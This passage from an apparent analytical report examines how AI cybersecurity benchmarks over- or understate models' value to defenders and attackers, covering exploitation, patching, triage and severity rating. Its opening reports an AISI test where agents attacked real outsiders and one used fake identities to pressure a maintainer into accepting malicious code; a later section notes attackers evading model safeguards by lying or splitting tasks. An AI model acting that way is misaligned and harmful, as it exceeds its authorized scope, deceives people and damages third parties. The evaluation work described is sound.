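An AISI test from July 2026 shows why the caution is necessary. The institute gave models open internet access to download tools and ran a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test. One agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI's account of the test, had not explicitly told them how they could use the internet.

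A score that counts only whether the model reached its goal ignores any unauthorized attacks it made along the way. For a company, the harm from one such attack on an outsider could outweigh the benefit of a successful test of its own network. Having a person approve every risky step makes the work safer, but also slower than in the test.

### What defenders have that tests withhold

The mismatch can also make a score understate how much a model helps defenders. On Zero Energy, AISI gave the models an objective but no login credentials or other help. The administrators of a real network have passwords, plans, settings and logs, and can give a model as much of this as they think is safe. Someone who can read the settings can find a weak one much more easily than an intruder who has to infer them from outside.

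The same applies to software. The image library's maintainer has the source code, the system that builds it, the tests for its ordinary functions and a record of every past change. She also remembers why she wrote the row-copying function as she did. Capability tests differ in how much of this they give the model. The source code and working build environment in CyberGym-E2E are fairly close to what she has, but it includes no equivalent of a colleague who knows which parts of the code are fragile. A test that gives the model only the compiled program could greatly understate how much the model would help her.

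Lawful access also gives defenders the authority to act. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Security, its scanning tool for companies, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says they were faster than open-source projects largely because companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

A defender's information about her network does not make up for a small budget or a model that refuses her requests. Even the most detailed network plans won't help if the model refuses to examine the network at all, though they may matter more than anything else on the list if it accepts every request.

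### The same check for attackers

Attackers don't work under test conditions either. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's list of differences between its test and a real attack. Real attackers face safeguards and monitoring on the leading models, must first get into the target network, and must avoid or outpace a security team. In Zero Energy, a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

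Test targets may also be weaker than real ones. AISI turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well inside the simulation. In one of its challenges, Irregular disabled a browser's content sandbox, which confines malicious code from a web page. GPT-6 Astra's successful exploit would therefore not have fully compromised an ordinary browser. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He still urged organizations to strengthen their defenses, partly because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

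Safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. Montenegro cites a July 2026 finding by AISI and its American counterpart that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models on cyber tasks by about four to seven months. An attacker running such a model on their own computers doesn't have to get past a developer's account checks or classifiers. Defenders can use these models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyze the records of the July intrusion into its systems.

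Safeguards on the leading models could even hinder defenders more than attackers. An honest engineer who asks for an exploit, explains why and gets a refusal may give up, while an attacker can lie about his purpose or split the task into harmless-looking parts. A test with the safeguards off can't measure how often these tactics work, so evaluators would have to leave the safeguards on and try to get around them.

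Developers' risk ratings also depend on conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says its highest cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access." Applying that rating to a particular criminal group requires knowing whether the group has those tools and that access.

### Checking a score for one defender

A reader can make the comparison in four steps:

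1. List the test's conditions: safeguards, access tier, harness, money and time, number of attempts, operator, information, and freedom to act.
2. Choose a specific defender and write down her conditions next to them.
3. Mark each condition as matched or not. For each mismatch, note whether it makes the score too high or too low for her.
4. Rerun the test under her conditions. If that isn't possible, report the score together with the likely direction of the error.

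Suppose a security engineer works at a manufacturing company that has Daybreak Blue but not Red approval. She has heard that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and she wants to use the model to look for ways into her company's network.

| Condition | Zero Energy | The engineer | The score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and tier | Safeguards off | Standard safeguards, because Blue doesn't reduce refusals on this model | Too high |
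| Harness | AISI's set-up | A general coding agent | Uncertain |
| Money and time | Median of $168 and 15.4 hours | $50 and one night | Too high |
| Attempts | Success in each of 12 separate runs | One run | Matched |
| Operator | None | An engineer who can correct the model | Too low |
| Information | No credentials, but an accidental head start | Administrator access and network plans | Too low |
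| Freedom to act | A simulation without users | Live systems that have to keep running | Too high |

Some rows make AISI's result too high an estimate for her and others make it too low, so she can't tell by counting them whether to expect more or less than that result. It makes sense for her to check the safeguards first, because a refusal at the start would reduce her success rate to zero whatever the other rows contain. She can do that in an afternoon by giving the model a few typical requests about a copy of one of her own systems. If it refuses them, her company can apply for Red, or she can use GPT-6 Sol, for which Blue does reduce refusals. However, the Zero Energy result doesn't apply to GPT-6 Sol.

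Sometimes the evaluators have already rerun the test under conditions closer to a defender's. Someone who can spend $5 per task on Opus 4.5 can use the 11.0% score from CyberGym-E2E instead of the 34.1%, if her other conditions are close to the test's. More often, defenders have to run a small test of their own. The maintainer could take 20 bugs she has already fixed, restore the code from before each fix, and see how many the model finds with her account and budget. Bugs from after the model's training are best because their fixes weren't in its training data.

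Twenty tasks give only a rough estimate. If the model found ten of the bugs, its true success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. That result would still reveal a large drop from a published score of 90%, and the run logs would show whether refusals, the budget or a lack of skill caused the drop.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British government's technology department (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes work on applying leading models to the government's own cyber defense. It notes that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use.

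## Separating shared skills from those only one side needs

Suppose the image library's maintainer puts 20 old bugs back into her code, and the model finds all of them. She then knows that it can find bugs in her code with her own account and budget, but she hasn't asked it to write any patches, so she doesn't know whether they would break anything.

Listing all the tasks that attackers and defenders each have to do, and marking those that need the same skill, helps show what a score leaves out.

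### Writing out both sides' work

An intruder who wants a hospital's patient records reads the library's code, finds the missing length check and makes a file that crashes the library. He then changes the file so that it gives him control of the computer that opens it, gets someone at the hospital to open it, moves from that computer to the one with the records, and copies them before anybody notices.

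The maintainer's first three tasks are the same. After that she has to triage the bug, look for others like it, repair the library without breaking it, and coordinate the release with the companies that ship the library in their products.

Published lists of attack and defense stages are useful for checking that the task list is complete. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven steps, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage, and defense into five: proactive testing, attack detection, triage and forensics, writing the fix, and deploying it. These stages are too broad to mark as shared or not. The "weaponization" step, for example, includes finding a vulnerability, which the maintainer also has to do, and writing malware, which she doesn't. Each task on the list should therefore have a single product, such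 as a patch or a file that crashes the program.

A skill is shared if attackers and defenders need the same product and judge it by much the same standard. Finding files that crash a program is a shared skill, because an attacker and the program's maintainer could each use the files the other found. Only the maintainer needs to write a patch, although an attacker can study it to learn where the bug was.

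| Skill | What the attacker needs | What the defender needs | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | An understanding of how the program handles a file | The same | Shared |
| Locating a flaw | One flaw he can use | Any flaw, as a first step | Shared |
| Reproducing it | A file that triggers the flaw | The same file, to confirm the flaw and test the patch | Shared |
| Writing an exploit | Control of a machine | Proof that a bug matters | Disputed |
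| Exploiting reliably | Success on victims' machines with their defenses on | Nothing, except in simulated attacks | Attacker-only |
| Moving through a network | A path from the first machine to the valuable one | Nothing, except in simulated attacks | Attacker-only |
| Staying unnoticed | Time to finish before someone reacts | Nothing, except in simulated attacks | Attacker-only |
| Exhaustive search | Nothing, since one flaw is enough | Every flaw an attacker might use | Defender-only |
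| Repair without breakage | Nothing | A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | Defender-only |
| Prioritizing | A worthwhile target, though a bad choice costs only one attempt | A sound order for handling reports | Defender-only |
| Coordinating | Nothing from the vendor | Agreement between finder, vendor and users on release and installation | Defender-only |

The invented test with its 60% score covers only the first three rows.

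### The disputed rows

Exploit writing is the hardest skill to classify as shared or needed by only one side. Wang and colleagues call it inherently dual-use, and a working exploit can help a maintainer decide which bug to fix first.

A defender needs less from an exploit than an intruder does. She only has to make it work once, on her own test machine, where she can switch off any defenses that get in the way, while an intruder has to make it work on machines that other people protect. The difference can be large. Mythos Preview lost most of its ExploitGym successes with common defenses back on. It therefore makes sense to split the exploitation row, counting a single demonstration on a test machine as a shared skill and exploitation that works against real defenses as a skill only the attacker needs.

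With some flaws, reproducing the bug can't be separated from exploiting it. If a website lets one customer delete another customer's files, deleting such a file both reproduces the bug and carries out the attack.

Which rows are attacker-only also depends on the defender. A penetration tester does most of an attacker's tasks for a living. The engineer who wanted to use GPT-6.2 Astra to look for ways into her company's network is in much the same position, so a score for moving through a network is relevant to her, but it is almost no use to the volunteer who maintains the image library.

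Guo and colleagues would treat several of the defender-only skills as shared. They argue that a model that can write patches and tests can also write malware and exploits, and that an agent that can configure systems automatically could also install malicious programs. This is plausible for general programming ability, but a patching score still doesn't measure exploitation skill, because a model can be much better at one than the other.

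Their list also maps defensive skills to offensive uses, but not the reverse. Knowing that both sides use a skill isn't enough to tell which side gains more from it. Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, but they base this on other arguments, mainly that attackers can tolerate failure and that defenders take a long time to deploy fixes.

Exhaustive search draws on the shared skill of locating a flaw, but the two sides judge it by different standards because a missed flaw matters far more to the defender than to the attacker. CWE-bench comes closer to the defender's task than most tests, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't tell the model what kind of weakness to look for or how many places in the code have it.

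Guo and colleagues point out that AI search is partly random, so two sides with equally good models may find different flaws in the same program. Suppose a program has ten flaws that are equally hard to find, and each side's model finds five of them at random. There are 252 ways to choose five flaws out of ten, so even if the defender fixes all five of hers in time, the attacker still has a usable flaw in 251 cases out of 252. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and both models would tend to find the easy ones, so their findings would overlap more. Still, equal scores for finding flaws don't mean that the two sides' gains cancel out.

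### BountyBench: three tasks on the same vulnerabilities

If finding, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities were all one skill, a model's scores on the three tasks should rise and fall together. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check this, because it sets all three tasks for each of 40 known vulnerabilities in 25 real open-source systems. Companies had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485 for each vulnerability.

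One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code deleted whatever project a user named, without checking that the project belonged to the user's organization.

- In the Detect task, the model gets the code, a running server and two user accounts. It has to find a vulnerability and submit an exploit for it. The exploit passes if it works on the current version and fails on a repaired one, or if it visibly disrupts the system, for instance by making the server unavailable.
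- In the Exploit task, the model also gets the original bug report and a script that checks for a particular result, here the disappearance of another user's project.
- In the Patch task, the model gets details of the vulnerability and has to change the code. The researchers then run their own exploit, which must fail, and tests of the system's ordinary functions, which must pass. For Lunary, one extra condition in a database query was enough.

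The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed within three attempts. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and later ones are much stronger, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. "Custom" is a simple harness that the researchers built, and Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Model | Harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
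| o3-high | Custom | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| o4-mini | Codex CLI | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Custom | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Custom | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Custom | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

With o3-high, Codex CLI found 5 of the 40 vulnerabilities, exploited 19 and patched 36. A company that knew only the Patch score would have expected far too much help with finding bugs, while relying on the Detect score alone might have led it to dismiss a model that could fix nine out of ten reported bugs.

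Zhang and colleagues describe the Codex and Claude Code agents as more capable at defense, but that doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because the tasks differ in difficulty. A model that scores 90% on an easy defensive task and 47.5% on a hard offensive one may be equally skilled at defense and offense.

The name of the Exploit task is also a little misleading. The model has a full report and can check its work against the script, and BountyBench compares the task to an organization reproducing a report it has received. For most purposes, the score therefore belongs in the table's shared "reproducing" row. BountyBench has no task that requires a model to get past a security team, move through a network or stay unnoticed, so even a perfect Exploit score would not show whether a model has the skills in the attacker-only rows.

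#### The effect of the harness

The same model could score higher on offense or on defense depending on the software around it. In the custom harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher on Exploit than on Patch. In Claude Code, it scored 30 percentage points higher on Patch than on Exploit. Moving o3-high from the custom harness to Codex CLI raised its Exploit score by 10 points and its Patch score by 55.

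Zhang and colleagues think the coding agents' editing tools explain much of this. Codex CLI has a command that checks whether a change is valid before applying it. The custom agents had to edit files with raw shell commands, and GPT-4.1 wasted many steps on one task trying to apply its own patch. Tools for editing code help less with writing exploits.

The tools may not be the whole explanation, because the custom agents were limited to 50 model calls and had tight limits on the text they could read and write at each step, while the coding agents had no such limits. Codex CLI also refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, compared with 0.37% for o3-high in the custom harness. These refusals may have lowered the Codex agents' Exploit scores.

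With only 40 tasks, some of the gaps could be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead on Exploit in the custom harness is four tasks, and no difference between agents on Exploit was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two Patch scores just overlap. But the Patch gap for o3-high is clear, and large enough to show that a repair score measures the model and harness together.

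#### Patches that stopped the attack and broke the program

The Patch task also shows why "repair without breakage" needs its own row. In the custom harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped the exploit in 34 of the 40 tasks, but only 24 of those patches kept the system working. It would have scored 85% instead of 60% on a test that checked only whether the exploit failed. Claude Code stopped the exploit every time but broke something five times.

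In one of the failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed a vulnerability in PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning framework, by rewriting how the program handled incoming data. The patch stopped the exploit but caused seven of the framework's 50 core tests to fail. An attacker has no reason to care about those failures, but a company that runs the framework might prefer the original bug until someone writes a better patch.

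*Not Just Any Example* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. A model that writes good code still has to know which kind of fix will restore the security rule the bug violated in that program. The rule might be a memory limit or a permission check.

### Firefox: finding far more than the model could exploit

BountyBench's tasks use known bugs. In early 2026, Anthropic researchers compared finding new bugs with exploiting them in the Firefox web browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

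The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the bugs they had reported and asked it to exploit them. To pass, it had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. They ran the test several hundred times and spent about $4,000 on model use. The model produced a working exploit in two cases, or roughly $2,000 per exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding a vulnerability costs about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

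Even those two exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox. Under the distinction suggested above, they count as demonstrations on a test machine, not as reliable exploitation.

The result is good evidence that a model can be strong in the shared rows and weak at exploitation. But it doesn't give a reliable success rate for exploitation, because some of the failures may have been with bugs that nobody could exploit. The team had sent Mozilla 112 reports, and some of them had nothing to do with security.

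Ben Asher and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. The experiment supports the claim about identifying vulnerabilities, but it includes no comparable count of successful fixes, and Mozilla wrote its own patches for these bugs.

Mozilla's experience also suggests that defenders don't always need exploits to prove that a bug matters. Its engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches helped them trust the reports, but they didn't list full exploits. Mozilla rated 14 bugs as high-severity, although the model could exploit at most two of them. Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in the next release. A vendor with less expertise or more skepticism might have wanted more proof.

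Ben Asher and colleagues didn't expect the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them to last. Later exploitation scores, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ExploitGym, suggest they were right. ExploitGym isn't comparable with the Firefox test, but anyone citing the March result as a defensive advantage should first check whether it holds for a newer model.

### Whether defenders have to learn to attack

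Zhuo and colleagues would object to treating exploitation as mainly the attacker's skill. They think defenders have to build and measure offensive ability because good defense depends on it.

The argument starts from the premise that restraining models won't keep AI out of attackers' hands, because attackers can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Attacks by AI agents are therefore coming, and defenders need to know what they will look like. Existing defensive tools can find vulnerabilities but struggle to predict which ones attackers will use and how. An agent that attacks a copy of the defender's system can supply that information, and its successful attacks show what to repair first.

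They propose that researchers build tests covering the whole course of an attack, including steps that current benchmarks omit, such as chaining exploits together. They also propose that researchers train agents on hacking itself instead of guiding general models through fixed procedures. Organizations would keep the resulting agents inside closely monitored simulations, where the agents' attacks can be used to suggest patches, write regression tests and build separate agents that only defend.

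Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might avoid AI agents because the agents are unreliable, but point out that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still spread because they were cheap. They also acknowledge that AI progress might stall, but argue that current models already strain existing defenses. Their answer is weaker on the risk that hacking agents could end up with the wrong people. They suggest strict access controls and concede that this risk remains a significant challenge.

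Part of their case has good support, because testing a repair requires an attack. BountyBench's researchers had to write a working exploit for every vulnerability before they could score patches. One exploit may not be enough. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that after a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another one still worked in 92 of 524 checks, some of them on unfinished repairs. A defender who can't attack her own patch may not notice that it blocks only one exploit.

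BountyBench gives mixed evidence on whether a model has to be good at attacking to write good patches. o4-mini in Codex CLI had the lowest Exploit score of all eight agents and tied for the highest Patch score. Across the eight, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the five agents in the custom harness, where differences in tools can't hide a connection between the skills, it is about 0.8. This is consistent with more capable models tending to be better at both, though five models are too few to rule out chance.

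Heldt and Turk's team also compared two newer models in the same harness, on 209 known memory bugs. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs.

Neither study trained a model to attack and then measured whether its repairs improved. Testing the strongest version of the claim this way would require two copies of the same model, one with offensive training and one without. Zhuo and colleagues' plan doesn't depend on that version, since they want to release agents that can repair software but not attack it.

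For now, a defender can choose one model to write patches, based on its repair score in the harness she will use, and a different model to attack those patches, based on its exploitation score.

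## Checking for triage and severity judgment

The image library's maintainer begins triage by running the file attached to the report to check whether the flaw is real. An administrator at the hospital has to judge whether anyone could exploit the flaw in his installation. If his server opens only pictures from the hospital's own scanners, an outsider may have no way to get a harmful file to it. Both also have to decide how serious the flaw is compared with everything else in their queues, such as a report that strangers can log in without a password.

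### What the usual scores measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, explain that an assessor fills in eight fields. Four describe the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user must do something. One records whether the damage extends to a part of the system under a different security authority. The last three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula then produces the score. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

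For the image library, the formula gives 5.5 if a user has to open the file and the program only crashes. The score rises to 7.8 if opening the file gives the attacker full control, and to 9.8 if a server opens uploaded pictures automatically and the attacker gains control of the server. The missing check is the same in all three cases, so the rating depends on what the assessor believes about the attack and how people use the library.

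*Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the CVSS base score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) says that the score doesn't recommend an action either. CVSS has optional fields for an organization's circumstances, but someone who knows those circumstances has to fill them in.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past exploitation to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Al Haddad and colleagues cite estimates that attackers exploit only 2% to 7% of vulnerabilities. EPSS doesn't measure how much harm an attack would do to a given organization. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) adds that EPSS is a global model, which an organization has to adjust for its own defenses. EPSS also covers only vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalog, so the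 maintainer can't look up a flaw just reported to her privately.

Reachability is whether an attacker can get input to the flawed code in a running system. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* gives an example from the security company Tuskira, in which a critical flaw in the web server nginx seems to affect 1,200 installations. Only three need emergency action after checks on whether each installation includes the faulty module, uses the affected feature and accepts connections from the internet, along with similar checks. Reachability doesn't cover how much damage an attack would do or whether anybody is likely to try one.

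Scoring systems can prioritize the same vulnerabilities very differently. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarizes a comparison of CVSS, EPSS and two other systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five ranked in the top 100 under all four systems.

### Why offense tests don't measure triage

In CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, every task contains a known bug, so the correct answer is never that the program is fine. *AgentXploit* (2026) withholds the description and location of each flaw in its 72 tasks, but each task still uses a version of the software that has a real flaw. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would be right every time. The only penalty for a wrong guess is lost time.

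Most real code is sound, so a model that detects most bugs can still produce mostly false reports. In a hypothetical example, a model examines 1,000 places in a program, of which 10 (1%) are vulnerable. It flags 8 of the 10 vulnerable places (80%) and about 20 of the 990 sound ones (2%). The maintainer receives about 28 reports, and only 8 of them, or about 29%, are real bugs.

The next table keeps the model the same and changes only the share of places that are vulnerable.

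| Vulnerable places | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in most offense tests | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 1% | 8 | about 20 | 29% |

Making the model better at finding bugs would hardly help the maintainer in the last row. Even if the model caught all ten bugs, the share of reports that are real would rise only to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 80%, but a typical offense score would stay the same.

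The assumed false alarm rate of 2% may also be too low. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested models on individual functions and found rates of 15% to 46% for the leading general-purpose ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples. At a rate of 15%, the model in the example would send almost 150 false reports along with its 8 true ones. The paper argues for specialized security models. Its own had a false alarm rate of 9.7%, which would still produce 96 false reports.

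"False positive rate" can mean the share of sound places that a tool flags (2% in the example) or the share of its reports that are false (71%). *RealVuln* (2026) reports that developers tend to stop trusting a tool when false positives exceed roughly 30%. If that threshold refers to the share of reports that are false, the model in the example far exceeds it, even though it flags only 2% of sound places.

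A second check can filter out many of the false reports. Suppose the model tries to demonstrate each flaw before reporting it, and this removes 19 of the 20 false reports and none of the true ones. Then eight of the nine remaining reports are real.

Models can do some of this checking by reading. *QASecClaw* (2026) had a model review alerts from Semgrep, a conventional code scanner. For one type of flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, the review raised the share of alerts that were real from 53% to 90% and discarded hardly any real flaws. If only 5 in 100 alerts had been real to begin with, the same filter would have left about 5 real alerts and 13 false ones. A rate that low is realistic for some projects. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports in the bug bounty of curl, a widely used program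 for transferring data, below 5% before the project closed the bounty.

### Project Glasswing: mostly real, often overrated

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in important software. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202.

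Of the 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, the reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 658 were 165 false reports and 493 real flaws, about three quarters of the total, that the model had rated too severely. A defender who reserved her urgent queue for high and critical bugs would have had all 658 in it by mistake.

So the model was good at finding real flaws and noticeably worse at judging how serious they were. An offense test would have measured at most the first skill. The result is much better than the 29% in the constructed example, but the two aren't directly comparable because the reviewers saw only findings the model had rated highly.

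The percentages apply only to the findings that the reviewers assessed. Anthropic extrapolates from them to nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, which holds only if the other 4,450 highly rated findings resemble the assessed ones. The sample excludes everything the model rated medium or low, so it can't be used to measure how often the model rated a serious flaw too low. It also excludes bugs the model missed.

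"Valid" is a fairly weak standard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its count of valid findings includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Some of those flaws are in code that isn't typically reachable, so a finding can be valid without being severe.

The curl project's experience was much worse than the average. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se, reports that a Mythos analysis of curl listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's security team decided that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The false positives described behavior that curl's documentation already warned about. The lead developer still praised the report, which described about twenty bugs in all with barely any false positives. The model mainly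 erred in judging which problems were vulnerabilities.

#### The November ratings

Anthropic (2026) has since published a table on its disclosure dashboard comparing severity ratings for 1,868 findings by its Claude models. The rows show Claude's rating and the columns show the outside firm's.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
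| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's severity ratings match the firms' exactly on 88.0% of the findings, but rating every finding "high" would have matched on 65%. Agreement is weakest on the findings Claude called critical, which matter most for the order of the queue. The firms confirmed that rating for 170 of the 302, or 56%. When the ratings differed, Claude's was too high 169 times and too low 56 times.

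In this table, the firms confirmed 96% of Claude's high or critical ratings as high or critical, compared with 69% of the valid findings in May. This difference doesn't show a large improvement in judgment, because findings that the firms marked down are less likely to appear in the table. The table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with priority given to severe ones.

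Anthropic attributes part of the disagreement to maintainers often having their own severity rules, which the firms take into account but Claude can't see when it rates a finding. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, objects that the published records omit the CVSS fields behind each rating, so outsiders can't tell what inflates Claude's ratings. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also criticizes the company for asking people to trust it without releasing details. Both wrote in the program's first months, but readers still can't recalculate an individual severity rating from the table.

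### Testing severity judgment directly

Feng and colleagues tested severity rating on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities. For each report, the researcher and the vendor had already agreed on a full set of CVSS fields. Eight models scored the reports under up to four kinds of prompt.

The best combinations of model and prompt assigned the correct severity level to 49.58% of the reports. Labeling every report "medium" would have been correct for 39.17%. Every combination overrated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly labeled more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

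Feng and colleagues suggest that low ratings are difficult because reports rarely contain enough information to rule out every plausible route to serious harm, whereas one such route is enough for a high rating. They also noticed that the models often treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned possible consequences. Every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidential data as high, although the flaw hadn't disclosed any data.

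These were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers tried a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. In one, a website let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored it 6.1. When the researchers separated the observed effect from the claimed consequences, the score fell to 4.2.

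The correct answer for that report is uncertain, since Huntr labeled it 8.1 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. Some of the errors in the larger test may therefore be defensible judgments, though that wouldn't explain why the models so consistently overrated severity.

Other tests use short catalog descriptions instead of full reports. *From Description to Score* (2025), which Feng and colleagues cite, tested models on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. GPT-5 filled in the individual CVSS fields with about 79% average accuracy, but the study didn't ask models for the final score. If errors in the eight fields were independent, a model with 79% accuracy would get all eight right only about 15% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure could be higher, but per-field accuracy still overstates how accurate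 the final ratings are.

#### Predicting attacks and ordering the queue

Evidence on predicting exploitation is thinner. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* reports tests of 72 set-ups for predicting exploitation early and of five pretrained language models. The language models did poorly without extra security training. Such tests can also overstate a model's predictive ability if the model sees discussions written after attackers started using the vulnerability. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) therefore limits the model to evidence that was public when the triage decision had to be made.

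A high exploitation score also isn't evidence that a model can predict which vulnerabilities attackers will choose. *FORGE* (2026) had AI agents attack known vulnerabilities and found that they succeeded about as often whether EPSS rated exploitation likely or unlikely.

Al Haddad and colleagues tested the whole decision on 384 vulnerabilities with SSVC, a framework developed by CISA and Carnegie Mellon University. It combines evidence of exploitation, ease of automation, technical impact and potential harm to people or to an organization's mission. The result is one of four decisions, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately. The public dataset had no information on harm to a particular organization, so the researchers invented three organizations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure center.

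All four models chose a response that was too urgent more often than one that was not urgent enough. Only Gemini got most decisions right, with about 22,200 correct and 11,900 too urgent. The models are from 2024 and early 2025 and are now far out of date. The upward bias is still notable because Feng and colleagues and Anthropic's reviewers also found it, using different models and methods.

### Whether exploit-writing skill makes triage easier

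Someone could reply that a model good at writing exploits doesn't need much separate skill at triage, because breaking into a test machine through a flaw proves the flaw is real. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found Mythos Preview useful for triage because it could combine several low-severity bugs into a serious attack. A person grading each bug alone might have given them all low priority.

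A test that runs the code can also settle questions that discussion can't. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to find objections, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

The reply is weaker for flaws that cause no crash, such as missing access checks. *Antaeus* (2026) tested models on flaws in program logic and found that an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 detected 7 vulnerabilities among 240 findings. Before a machine can check an exploit for such a flaw, someone has to write the security rule that the exploit should break. *MobileCybench* (2026) does this for mobile apps, with automatic checks for each app's security rules. These checks let maintainers rank reports by what an exploit demonstrates instead of what its author claims, but preparing them took about 30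 hours of work per app.

Even a convincing demonstration of a bug may not settle how severe it is. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a memory bug in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report included a packaged environment for reproducing the bug, and curl's team confirmed it within hours. The team then rated it high but not critical, because an attack needs an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's system and a particular arrangement of memory. The demonstration saved time in confirming the bug, but people still had to estimate how often those conditions occur to rate its severity.

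According to posts published alongside *Scrutinize our assessments* on daniel.haxx.se, curl's developers can't see how people use the program, so they grade each flaw from the curl project's point of view alone and don't publish CVSS scores. They also receive many AI-generated reports about option combinations that can demonstrate a flaw but that nobody is likely to use. An exploit can prove that such a combination is unsafe even when fixing it isn't urgent.

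### What a test has to add

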